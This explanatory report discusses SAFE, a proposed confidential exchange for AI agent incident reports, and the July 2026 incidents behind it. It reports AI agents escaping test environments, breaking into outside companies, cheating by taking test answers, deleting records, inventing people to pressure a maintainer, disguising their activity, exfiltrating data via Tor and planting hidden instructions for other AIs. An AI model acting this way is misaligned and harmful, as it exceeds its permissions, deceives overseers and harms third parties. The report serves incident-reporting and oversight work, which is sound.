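# The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE): the Open Secure AI Alliance's proposal for sharing reports of AI agent incidents

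## What SAFE is and the incidents that prompted it

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposed system for organisations to report security incidents and near misses involving AI agents confidentially. Its operators would warn anyone whose systems or data an agent had reached, look across the reports for safeguards that keep failing, and publish defences for others to adopt. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, announced the proposal in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* on 4 August 2026. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition, wrote the proposal. The chipmaker Nvidia had launched the alliance the week before, and it moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, as The Stack reported.

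SAFE is still a request for comments, a draft published so that outsiders can criticise it and propose changes. The draft is not binding, and anyone can raise objections or submit rewordings in its public GitHub repository. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as the current request for comments in early September 2026, and neither the alliance nor the foundation appears to have announced a revision, an adoption or a pilot since. When the draft came out, Cybersecurity Dive wrote that it was unclear how much support it would get, given that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had caused the incidents that prompted it, were not members of the alliance.

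An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A language model on its own only produces text, so a program called the harness gives it the task, runs the commands it outputs and feeds back the results, repeating this until the task is finished or someone stops it. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* compares the model to a brain and the harness to the body that acts. The harness can also record the commands that pass through it. In Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, compared this to an aircraft's flight recorder and said that the alliance had modelled SAFE on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety. If the operator, the organisation running the agent, keeps these records, investigators can retrace what the agent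 did step by step without having to rely on the model's own explanation.

### The incidents of July 2026

The first public account came from the victim, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had carried out from beginning to end. Over a weekend, the intruder spread through several internal server clusters and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public, but it had not yet established whether the intruder had touched any partner's or customer's data. The company's monitoring, which uses language models to separate real warnings from routine alerts, detected the intrusion, and the company reported it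 to the police. Hugging Face did not know whose agent this was or which model was driving it.

To find out what the agent had done, Hugging Face's security team had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. That was too many to read quickly by hand, so the team used AI agents. They first tried leading commercial models through their providers' APIs. The analysis required sending those models large quantities of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines. With it, they reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the agent had touched and separated real damage from decoys in hours, rather than the days such work usually takes. Running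 the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, from leaving the company.

Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before they need it, but said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further. *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (Mboizi, 2026) quotes him as saying that "closed AI blocked essential forensics", that an open-weight model helped contain the intrusion, and that this was why Nvidia and its partners had created the alliance. Hugging Face's disclosure credits GLM-5.2 with the forensic analysis but does not mention the model in its separate list of the steps that removed the intruder. The Stack also connected the alliance's launch with the release of Kimi-K3, a powerful open-weight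 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and with a wish to pool work on security tools for open-source projects. The blocked log analysis supports keeping open-weight models available, but the case for an incident exchange rests more on what came out over the following two weeks.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, announced that the intruder had been a group of its own models. The company had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well they could break into software. For the test, it had made them less likely to refuse such work and left off the filters that guard its public products. The test environment was meant to have no direct internet connection, but the models found a way out. They inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test, and took solutions from its production database to cheat.

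On 26 August, OpenAI published a much longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. They took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, an AI cloud platform, and compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure, but not OpenAI's customers' data. In an earlier update to its July statement, OpenAI had reported that the models used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services. Of the organisations affected by this one test run, only Hugging Face is known to have detected the activity itself.

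OpenAI was slow to recognise the incident as its own. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) sets out the sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. When Hugging Face went public on 16 July, OpenAI asked whether the breach affected it. Three days later, OpenAI's security staff began investigating suspicious activity on their own network. On 20 July, they asked Hugging Face to help cancel some Hugging Face credentials they had found during the investigation. They learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and only then realised that both companies were looking at the same event.

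OpenAI says that in late May one of its internal teams had already seen an agent using the internet where it should not have been able to, and agents leaving messages for one another on a shared server. In early July heavy agent traffic knocked that server out. The security team closed the weakness it knew about and rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed. The people leading that response did not know how far the agents had been communicating. Within a week agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. The May observation is close to a textbook near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, and it shows why a scheme like SAFE would collect near misses. It also shows a limit of such a scheme, because what one team knew did not reach another in the same company, and an outside exchange can only receive what somebody inside has recognised as worth reporting.

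OpenAI's announcement led its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own records. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 past runs of its cybersecurity tests in which a model might have reached the internet. It halted all such tests that day, and by the next day it had found three cases of Claude models breaking into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic published the details on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models' instructions described a simulated exercise with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using.

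In one case, Claude took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data at a company whose name matched a fictional target's. In another, the model published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to gain further access. In the third case, a research model compromised a company's internet-facing application and stopped after concluding that its target was real. The earliest incident was in April. None of the incidents came to light through the victims. Anthropic notified all three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had noticed nothing.

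Anthropic later corrected both the number of incidents and its explanation of them. In August, while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, it found a fourth break-in, from January 2026, in transcripts that its search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, reasoning that Claude had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. After closer study, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote in their reasoning, and that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic also stated in the later report that the model in the first case had deleted records. A company writing in a hurry about its own agent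 can get both the extent and the cause of an incident wrong, and an exchange that relied only on first reports would repeat those mistakes.

SAFE appeared five days after Anthropic's disclosure. On the same day, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident from its own work. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, this time in a test whose designers had deliberately given it internet access.

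The OpenAI and Anthropic cases both involved a control failure, the failure of a safeguard that should have prevented or caught the event. Both companies ran models with reduced protections in environments they wrongly believed were sealed, and neither was watching closely enough to notice at the time. SAFE's analysts would look for patterns like this. Anthropic found its own cases because OpenAI had published a report, which is good evidence that one operator's report can help another. It is weaker evidence for SAFE, because ordinary public disclosure was enough. A confidential channel would have to elicit reports of cases that companies are unwilling to publish, and the July incidents do not show whether it would.

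### Incident reporting, threat intelligence and vulnerability disclosure

Much of the press presented SAFE as a more familiar kind of project, one for sharing threat intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's headline was *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, and SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* describes the aim as turning incidents into "actionable threat intelligence". Nvidia encouraged this reading in its announcement, which praises the open sharing of threat intelligence a few lines after describing a scheme for collecting incidents and near misses.

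Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave, which helps others defend themselves. Hugging Face gathered some when it extracted the intruder's traces from its logs. Another hosting company could use those traces to search its own systems for the same intruder.

In vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a product reports it to the maker, who can then fix it. After its models reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, OpenAI reported the flaw to the vendor.

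Incident reporting means telling a designated recipient what went wrong, what it affected and which safeguards failed. Anthropic's July account is a public example. Under SAFE, a similar account would go to the exchange in confidence, and separate warnings would go to the organisations whose systems Claude had entered.

SAFE combines features of information sharing and incident reporting. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop at the US standards agency, describes information sharing as a continuous exchange in many directions for collective learning. It describes incident reporting as a formal, one-way notice, usually from a company to a public authority, within a fixed time after the event. SAFE's draft has the triggers and deadlines of incident reporting, but the reports would go to a body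 outside government, and their purpose would be collective learning, as in information sharing. The term "incident-reporting and learning scheme" is clumsy, but it describes the proposal better than "threat intelligence" does.

Threat intelligence examines an adversary's conduct, whereas the reviews that the Linux Foundation describes would examine the operator's whole system, from the model and its safeguards to the tools, monitoring, staff and suppliers. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) lists "agent misbehavior" among the things organisations would share, and the passages of the draft that Axios quotes leave little doubt that this includes misbehaviour by an operator's own agents. "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," according to the draft, and an operator would still have to report an incident in which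 the agent mistook a real environment for a simulated one. That second provision fits Anthropic's July explanation so closely that the drafters very probably had it in mind.

A scheme limited to threat intelligence would miss some of the lessons of the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face was attacked, and the traces in its logs were useful to other defenders. But the attacker was OpenAI's own software, and OpenAI had caused the break-in by accident. Its useful knowledge was about a test environment that leaked and warnings that did not reach the right people. An exchange for information about adversaries has no obvious place for a member to report an accident like this.

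Vulnerability disclosure also leaves out some agent incidents. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that when a model uses access it should never have had, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". This was so in Anthropic's cases, where the test environment had an open connection and the models exploited no new flaw. It applies only partly to OpenAI's, where the models used unknown flaws that OpenAI reported and vendors could fix. Fixing those flaws still would not have told other laboratories that models under test might look for the answers on someone else's servers. Krell expected near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails attracts no press coverage and its operator has no reason to publish the attempt.

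The Linux Foundation argues that SAFE is needed because companies tend to investigate AI security incidents internally, and what they learn stays inside the company. It says there was "no broadly adopted community framework for confidentially sharing AI operational failures", for identifying recurring control failures, or for turning the lessons into defences that others can reuse.

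## Who drafted SAFE, who belongs and who would control it

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, eight days before member companies proposed SAFE to fill this gap. The alliance was meant to give people who defend computer systems advanced AI tools that they can inspect, change and run themselves. In its announcement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Nvidia invited others to build and share such tools and warned governments against blanket restrictions on open models. The announcement does not mention an incident exchange, so the first members did not sign up for one by joining.

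### The alliance's members and the drafters

Reports differ on how many organisations founded the alliance, and "a few dozen" is about as precise as the evidence allows. SiliconANGLE wrote of roughly two dozen and Converge Digest of more than 40, and a count of 37 also circulated. Nvidia most likely kept adding names to its announcement, so people who counted them on different days in July could easily have reached different totals. By 25 October the announcement listed 122 organisations, including Nvidia, and called every one of them an "inaugural partner". But Amazon joined on 4 August, according to Nvidia's post about SAFE. Goodtech's *NVIDIA confie son alliance de sécurité IA à la Linux Foundation* (2026) reported that Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu version of Linux, joined only around the start of September. The "inaugural partner" label therefore doesn't indicate when an organisation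 joined.

Almost all the growth came in the first eight days. Nvidia put the membership at more than 120 on 4 August, and the October list is barely longer. SiliconANGLE named the investment company BlackRock as a member in August, but BlackRock is not on the October list. The total slightly overstates the number of independent organisations because it counts GitHub separately from its owner, Microsoft, and Red Hat separately from its owner, IBM.

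Grouped by their main business, the members look roughly like this:

| Type of member | Examples |
|---|---|
| Security companies | Check Point, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Okta, Palo Alto Networks, Wiz |
| Cloud, chip and equipment companies | Amazon, Cisco, Dell, G42, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung |
| Business software and data companies | Adobe, Databricks, Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow, Snowflake |
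| AI model developers | Cohere, Mistral, Poolside, Reflection AI, SpaceXAI |
| Makers of agents and programming tools | Cognition, GitHub, LangChain, OpenHands, Replit |
| Non-profits and open-source projects | EleutherAI, the Linux Foundation, Mozilla, vLLM |
| Companies in other industries | Capital One, DoorDash, Siemens, Uber, Visa |

Technology suppliers make up most of the list. The few companies from other industries matter to SAFE because they run agents on real payments and customer data. The list includes no government body, university, hospital or electricity company. It is fairly international and includes G42 from Abu Dhabi, NAVER and SK Telecom from South Korea, NTT from Japan and Infosys from India.

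A much smaller group wrote SAFE. The Linux Foundation names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat as contributors to the first draft, along with other alliance members it does not identify. Cisco makes networking equipment and security products, CrowdStrike sells security software and Red Hat sells open-source software to businesses. Of the five, only Hugging Face was directly involved in the July incidents, as a victim, and none of the companies whose agents caused those incidents is named as a drafter.

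The drafters also had a view on the wider dispute over open and closed AI. Red Hat describes the Hugging Face break-in as a danger that came from proprietary models, and says open-weight models were critical to resolving it. Hugging Face's own disclosure doesn't go that far. Red Hat also signed a Microsoft letter supporting open weights. This doesn't make the draft unsound, but a developer of closed models has some reason to ask how an exchange designed by these companies would describe the developer's failures.

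### Joining the alliance is not joining SAFE

Joining the alliance does not commit an organisation to report anything. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page invites newcomers to contribute tools, models or research, to work on shared standards with bodies such as the Open Source Security Foundation, and to help shape guidance for policymakers. When CrowdStrike (2026) explained on launch day why it had joined, it wrote about open models, shared tools and a widely distributed community of defenders. Nvidia's long list of members' contributions in August consists of software, models, evaluations and research, and includes no incident reports.

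SAFE would have its own membership. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft's deadlines apply to "SAFE members", and Axios describes duties on "participating companies". Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists the categories the draft would admit: model developers, organisations that deploy AI, enterprise customers, independent security researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, government and standards organisations, and "evaluation, hosting, cloud and tool providers". This is a broader group than the alliance has attracted so far, and none of the categories requires membership of the alliance.

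The more than 120 organisations cited in much of the coverage of SAFE are members of the alliance and do not necessarily support the reporting rules. SAFE is still a draft with no members, and none of the five named drafters appears to have publicly promised to file reports under it.

### The missing operators

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not members of the alliance when the draft came out, and they do not appear to have joined since. The Stack noted in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were still not members, and Nvidia's October list includes none of the three. The list also omits Meta and leading Chinese developers of open-weight models, such as Moonshot AI. It could be out of date, because organisations now enrol through the Linux Foundation, but it was recent enough to include Canonical. Google has an indirect connection through Wiz, a cloud-security company that it agreed to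 buy in 2025.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his company's decision when the alliance launched. The Stack reports that he was concerned about people turning open-weight models into weapons and called for mandatory safety testing of all AI models. He was objecting to the alliance's position on open models, not to sharing incident reports, which SAFE's drafters had not yet proposed. OpenAI and Google do not seem to have given reasons.

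All three companies work with the Linux Foundation or with alliance members in other settings. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from a group of companies that included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Linux Foundation's September newsletter (2026) reports that Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and others had developed TRACE, an open specification for producing verifiable evidence of how AI agents ran. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that in late August all three joined more than 100 companies in an open letter calling for a global effort on cyber defence. Given this record, some of them might plausibly take part in SAFE if it were clearly separate from the campaign for open models. However, sharing reports of their own failures would be a much larger commitment than signing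 a letter or funding software repairs.

How much SAFE would lose without these companies depends on who runs the agent. If a bank that belonged to SAFE ran an agent on one of Anthropic's models, the bank, as the operator, would report a failure. Cybersecurity Dive says that members would have to report incidents with both commercial and open-source systems. The exchange could therefore learn a good deal about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their customers. It would learn much less about the developers' own tests and research, which may involve newer models and weaker safeguards. The July incidents came from tests of that kind.

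If SAFE had been running in July with every current member of the alliance taking part, Hugging Face would have reported a break-in by an unknown agent. It could not have reported the leaking test environment, the models' reduced tendency to refuse or the warning signs in May, because only OpenAI had that information. The Anthropic cases would probably have produced no report at all, since the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

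Suppliers could fill part of this gap. Irregular, whose test environment Anthropic was using, is not on the alliance's list, but it would be eligible to join SAFE as an evaluation provider. It is unclear whether Irregular could report a client's incident without the client's permission. The Linux Foundation says SAFE would respect existing contractual obligations, and a company that tests unreleased models has probably signed strict contracts.

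In a comment on *Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID article about the proposal, Justin Philip Flores wrote that air traffic controllers can see what aircraft are doing without waiting for a pilot's report. He said a body that relies on AI companies to volunteer evidence lacks that leverage, and asked what SAFE could offer. Gabriel Accascina, who wrote the article, replied that it would offer "a common system of record, rather than no system at all".

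That defence is fair but modest, because operators are likely to report least to a voluntary record when they have the most to hide. Flores mentions a case that suggests a partial substitute for radar. When an Alibaba agent called ROME escaped its limits during training, a cloud firewall detected it, and the training team at first took the event for an ordinary security incident. A hosting company can sometimes see an agent's traffic before the people running the agent understand it, which is a good reason for SAFE to recruit cloud providers. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest, are already in the alliance.

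### Proposed governance

The Linux Foundation has explained the aims of SAFE's governance more clearly than how it would work. The governing body would be independent and represent organisations from across the AI industry and its users. No single vendor or industry segment would control the findings, and the same processes would apply to open and proprietary systems.

The promise about industry segments is harder to keep. One company would struggle to dominate a large membership, but security companies or supporters of open models could do so as a group, without conspiring. Many alliance members sell products that compete with closed models or that monitor agents. Those competing with closed models could benefit from a finding that blamed one, and those selling monitoring could benefit from a recommendation to buy more of it. The foundation's account doesn't include a rule reserving seats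 for each category of participant or requiring agreement across categories, either of which would help enforce the promise.

Governments would have a limited role in SAFE. Virtualization & Cloud Review lists government and standards organisations among the proposed members, while Accascina writes that the draft admits them as "non-controlling observers". Both descriptions could be right if SAFE has classes of membership with different rights. Observers could presumably attend and comment, but not decide what SAFE investigates or publishes. This restriction has a practical benefit, since a company may be less willing to share information with a body that its regulator helps to run. But it would also leave the public's representatives unable to stop members from agreeing to ignore an awkward pattern.

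The foundation's account leaves open who would pay for SAFE, how its members would vote, who would employ the people reading the reports, and who would hold the data. The answers affect whether anyone would send in a report, so these questions are more urgent than they would be for an ordinary software project.

If a handful of large sponsors paid for SAFE, its staff would have to investigate the companies that funded their salaries. Equal fees would avoid that but might exclude independent researchers, whom the draft proposes including. Public money would instead make SAFE dependent on governments, which would fit poorly with their role as observers.

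If each organisation had one vote, the alliance's technology suppliers could easily outvote its banks and manufacturers. It is also unclear which decisions would go to a vote. Members might reasonably vote on the format of a report, but letting them vote on whether a particular company's safeguard had failed would be much harder to defend.

SAFE could borrow employees from member companies or hire permanent staff. Borrowed employees would bring current technical knowledge, but they would also be reading about their competitors' serious failures. Permanent staff would be easier to trust but would cost more, and they would need enough skill to challenge an operator's own explanation. Anthropic's later correction of its July account shows that a second reading of the records can change the explanation of an incident. SiliconANGLE describes the alliance itself as the body that would analyse reports,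 while the foundation describes a SAFE working group with independent governance. A closed-model developer would probably care which of the two it was dealing with.

In aviation, NASA receives the reports and removes the names, and it neither regulates pilots nor runs an airline. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, a company commentary on the draft, argues that SAFE has no equivalent infrastructure. SAFE reports could contain credentials, internal prompts and descriptions of unfixed weaknesses, so whoever stored them would become an attractive target for attackers and lawyers.

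### The move to the Linux Foundation

On 2 September the Linux Foundation announced that it now governed the alliance, which Nvidia had launched five weeks earlier. It issued a press release on 14 September (Linux Foundation, 2026). The foundation said that neutral governance would speed up work on a shared, open set of defences.

The Linux Foundation had already joined the alliance as an inaugural partner on launch day, which it announced in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*, and had published the SAFE draft in August. As that title shows, the foundation favors open models, even though it is neutral between vendors. Nvidia's competitors have good reason to be more comfortable with the new arrangement. Developers that keep their models closed have less reason, because the new host agrees with the old one about open models, the issue that kept Anthropic away.

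The alliance has in practice become a Linux Foundation project. Its website now carries the foundation's copyright notice, trademark rules and general policies, and new members enrol through the foundation. The move did not make SAFE a working system, and no one has announced how it will be funded, how voting will work or who will hold its data. The foundation's usual structure does not automatically settle those questions. In many of its larger projects, each company that pays the highest membership fee appoints someone to the governing board. That works well enough for sharing the cost of software, but it would be an awkward way to run a body that examines the same companies' failures.

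The timing drew attention because Nvidia was also buying Hugging Face. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* reports that the agreement was reached on 2 September, the day of the alliance's move, and that the purchase is expected to close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced the deal the next day and promised that developers on the platform would not have to use Nvidia's hardware. Adding a retention package of up to $1 billion for Hugging Face's staff to the $11.9 billion price gives a total close to the $12.93 billion in that headline.

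Goodtech argues that handing the alliance to the foundation eased suspicions about Nvidia's commercial dominance, particularly after the purchase. The timing does not show that the purchase prompted the move, and Nvidia had ample reason to seek a neutral host anyway. If the purchase closes, two of SAFE's five named drafters will be one company, and Hugging Face, the only drafter that was a victim in July, will belong to the alliance's founder. Hugging Face would then be reporting its incidents as part of a company that sells chips to much of the AI industry, including firms whose agents might be responsible for those incidents.

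The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for cloud computing and AI, had criticised the new alliance in July for having no charter. The criticism was sound, because a charter normally sets out who may join, who decides and how members can remove the people in charge, and Nvidia's launch announcement contains none of this. The Cloud Security Alliance also publishes its own set of AI security controls, which makes the new alliance a potential competitor as well as a potential partner.

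The September move addressed part of the complaint by giving the alliance an established host that has its own policies. In early September, the alliance's home page still linked only to the foundation's general rules, not to a charter. Even a charter for the alliance would not be enough for SAFE, which needs rules on conflicts of interest and access to reports. A group sharing open-source tools can do without those rules.

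### Public and international institutions

Accascina himself objects, in CircleID, that SAFE's draft borrows the aviation model but leaves out its public intermediary and gives no role to any international public institution. He is a former official of the United Nations Development Programme and holds a commercial pilot's licence. He once filed a report with NASA's aviation system after misunderstanding a radio call and flying through a corner of Class B airspace, the controlled airspace around a busy airport. He trusted the system because NASA is a public institution with no power to punish and no commercial stake.

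He thinks this matters because whoever runs SAFE would help decide what counts as an AI incident, how to classify it and which evidence is relevant. Making those decisions is a form of governance even when a private body does it. Companies close to the main AI markets would naturally build the system around their own concerns and vocabulary. International institutions could bring nearly universal membership, public legitimacy and contacts in the countries where he expects the harms of deployed AI to concentrate. The alliance's international members do not answer this objection, because they are companies too.

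Accascina draws a comparison with ICANN, the private non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. He contributed to the 1998 US government paper that began the process of creating it. He does not fault the choice of private leadership, because industry had speed and technical skill and was insulated from government machinery, but he thinks it was a mistake to suppose that international legitimacy and accountability could come later with little difficulty. The US government did not finish handing over its oversight role until 2016, 18 years after the paper, which Accascina rounds to twenty years of catching up.

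He therefore wants industry to go ahead, and he cites SAFE's appearance a week after the alliance formed as a sign of how much faster industry moves than governments. Another organisation may need a warning long before governments could agree on a treaty or a common form, and waiting for an international body would have left the lessons from July unshared. Companies also hold the logs and employ people who can interpret them.

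His condition is that wider participation begin before the pilot ends, with fair access to testing for organisations in different countries. By the end of the pilot, he argues, the categories and working relationships will be established, and the early participants will have gathered evidence that latecomers lack. Public institutions would help define incident categories, data formats and tests, and would distribute lessons after SAFE had removed identifying details. He does not ask for them to have a veto or access to confidential reports. He suggests the OECD, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN's new bodies on AI, and urges them to comment on the draft instead of waiting for an invitation.

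The ICANN comparison is useful but imperfect, because nobody would have to use SAFE. The internet needs a single agreed system of names, so people who disliked ICANN still had to live with its decisions. With SAFE, a government or a group of companies could set up a rival exchange with different categories. That makes an unrepresentative SAFE less dangerous than an unrepresentative ICANN, but it also means SAFE needs legitimacy sooner. ICANN could spend years repairing its legitimacy while everyone went on using its system, whereas SAFE would first have to persuade OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to join.

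## Which events must be reported and what evidence must be kept

Under the SAFE draft, whether members must report an incident depends mainly on what an AI system has done to someone else's systems or data. According to Axios, members would report an incident if an AI system accessed or exploited a third party's system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a production target (a live system rather than a test copy) after its operator suspected that the activity was unauthorised. Other summaries of the draft group disruption of a third party's system with unauthorised access, and add a fourth trigger, an agent's escape from a boundary with effects on a third party.

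### The four triggers

Unauthorised access would probably account for most reports. It covers the July break-ins and several cases that came to light later. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system and how Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Both incidents would count even if the agents had taken nothing. Including disruption would also cover an agent that never got past a login page but sent so many requests that the site stopped working.

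"Authorisation" is harder to apply when an agent uses a service that is open to everyone. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model asked to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model went to the State Department's live site and submitted 20 unfinished visa applications through the real form during May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been breached. The model had used the site much as any member of the public could, but nobody had authorised it to apply for visas. If the trigger depends on the website owner's permission to connect, this case probably falls outside it, but the case falls inside if the trigger depends on the operator's permission to act. This wider reading would be more useful to SAFE because the safeguard that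 failed was on the operator's side.

The boundary trigger requires an effect on a third party, so it would not cover an agent that escaped its sandbox (the isolated environment in which an operator runs it) but moved only within the operator's own network. Most escapes that affect a third party also involve unauthorised access, so the two triggers overlap heavily. The boundary trigger would matter most when an escaped agent did harm without unauthorised access, for example by publishing malicious software for others to download.

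The confidential-data trigger is likely to matter more to ordinary businesses than to AI laboratories. For example, a bank might give a customer-service agent access to too many records, and the agent might show one client's details to another. This would expose confidential data even though the agent stayed within every technical limit.

Continued probing covers activity that has not yet succeeded, such as scanning a company's servers or guessing passwords. It is meant for operators who have grounds for concern but let the agent continue. Since the duty depends on the operator's suspicion, a company that watches its agents closely takes on an obligation that an inattentive one avoids. The harm is limited because a successful break-in would be reportable anyway, so the exchange would mostly miss failed attempts that nobody was watching.

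These thresholds are much lower than those in American state law, because SAFE's main trigger requires only access, while the state laws focus on serious harm. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met California's definition of a critical safety incident, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

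### Near misses

Members would also have to report "certain near misses", in Axios' words, a phrase that leaves open how SAFE would choose them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also defines near misses by the harm that could have followed. It warns that its definition may not be usable as it stands, and that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025.

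But agents run into barriers all the time. An agent that tries to open a file, gets an error message and tries something else could have caused harm if the file had been accessible. Uber runs more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. If one in a thousand included a blocked attempt like this, Uber alone would have about 200 candidate reports every day.

SAFE could narrow this down by asking what stopped the agent. If a permission check refused a request as its designers intended, the safeguard worked and there is little to report. If a person noticed, or the agent gave up by itself, the safeguards had already failed. Under this test, OpenAI's discovery in May that an agent could reach the internet from a supposedly closed environment would clearly qualify for reporting. But the test would leave out some of the reports that Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted earlier, expects to be the most valuable,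 in which an agent probes a boundary and fails. SAFE could collect periodic counts of these attempts and descriptions of their patterns instead of a full report on each one.

### Why intent does not decide

Under the draft, the decision to report an incident does not depend on intent. By contrast, prosecutors using the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, must prove that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta see no clearly responsible party when an AI system acts by itself. Courts consider intent because they are deciding whether to punish someone. SAFE would not punish anyone, and an affected organisation has to cancel the same stolen credentials whether the agent was malicious, confused or badly configured.

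Under the draft, a belief that the environment was simulated may explain an incident but "does not remove the duty to report it". The belief could be the agent's or that of an operator who thought its test had no connection to the internet; the sentence doesn't specify. The rule makes sense in both cases. An operator's mistaken belief about its own test environment is often the control failure that SAFE would want to study.

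Experimental evidence now supports the rule's treatment of the agent's belief. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues' *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examins a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. The researchers ran the model in simulated copies of the test and examined its reasoning. Mythos 5 frequently concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other providers behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

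If incidents were exempt from reporting when the agent mistakenly believed its actions weren't real, operators could find support for the exemption in the transcripts of a great many incidents. Checking whether the belief was sincere would also take too long, because a reporting rule has to work in the first few days. When AISI published its report on the incident on 4 August, it was not certain when the agent had understood that its actions were real. The detailed studies by AISI and Anthropic came out eleven weeks later, on 23 October.

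One drawback of the rule is that it makes even trivial accidents reportable, because the triggers, as reported, set no minimum level of harm. For example, a mistyped address could send an agent into the wrong company's test server for a few seconds. Sorting reports by severity would help, provided that severity was judged by what the agent reached and not by its reasoning.

### Three test cases

AISI's own incident is a good test of the triggers because little about it fits them neatly. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's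 GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to pressure one maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent files to real people and tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might read and obey them. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

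The malicious submission was not clearly unauthorised access, because anyone can open a GitHub account and propose a change. It could still count because the agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke the site's terms of service. It is also doubtful that the boundary trigger applies. AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox, and it had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people). There is no sign that the agents obtained confidential data, and AISI stopped them once it became suspicious.

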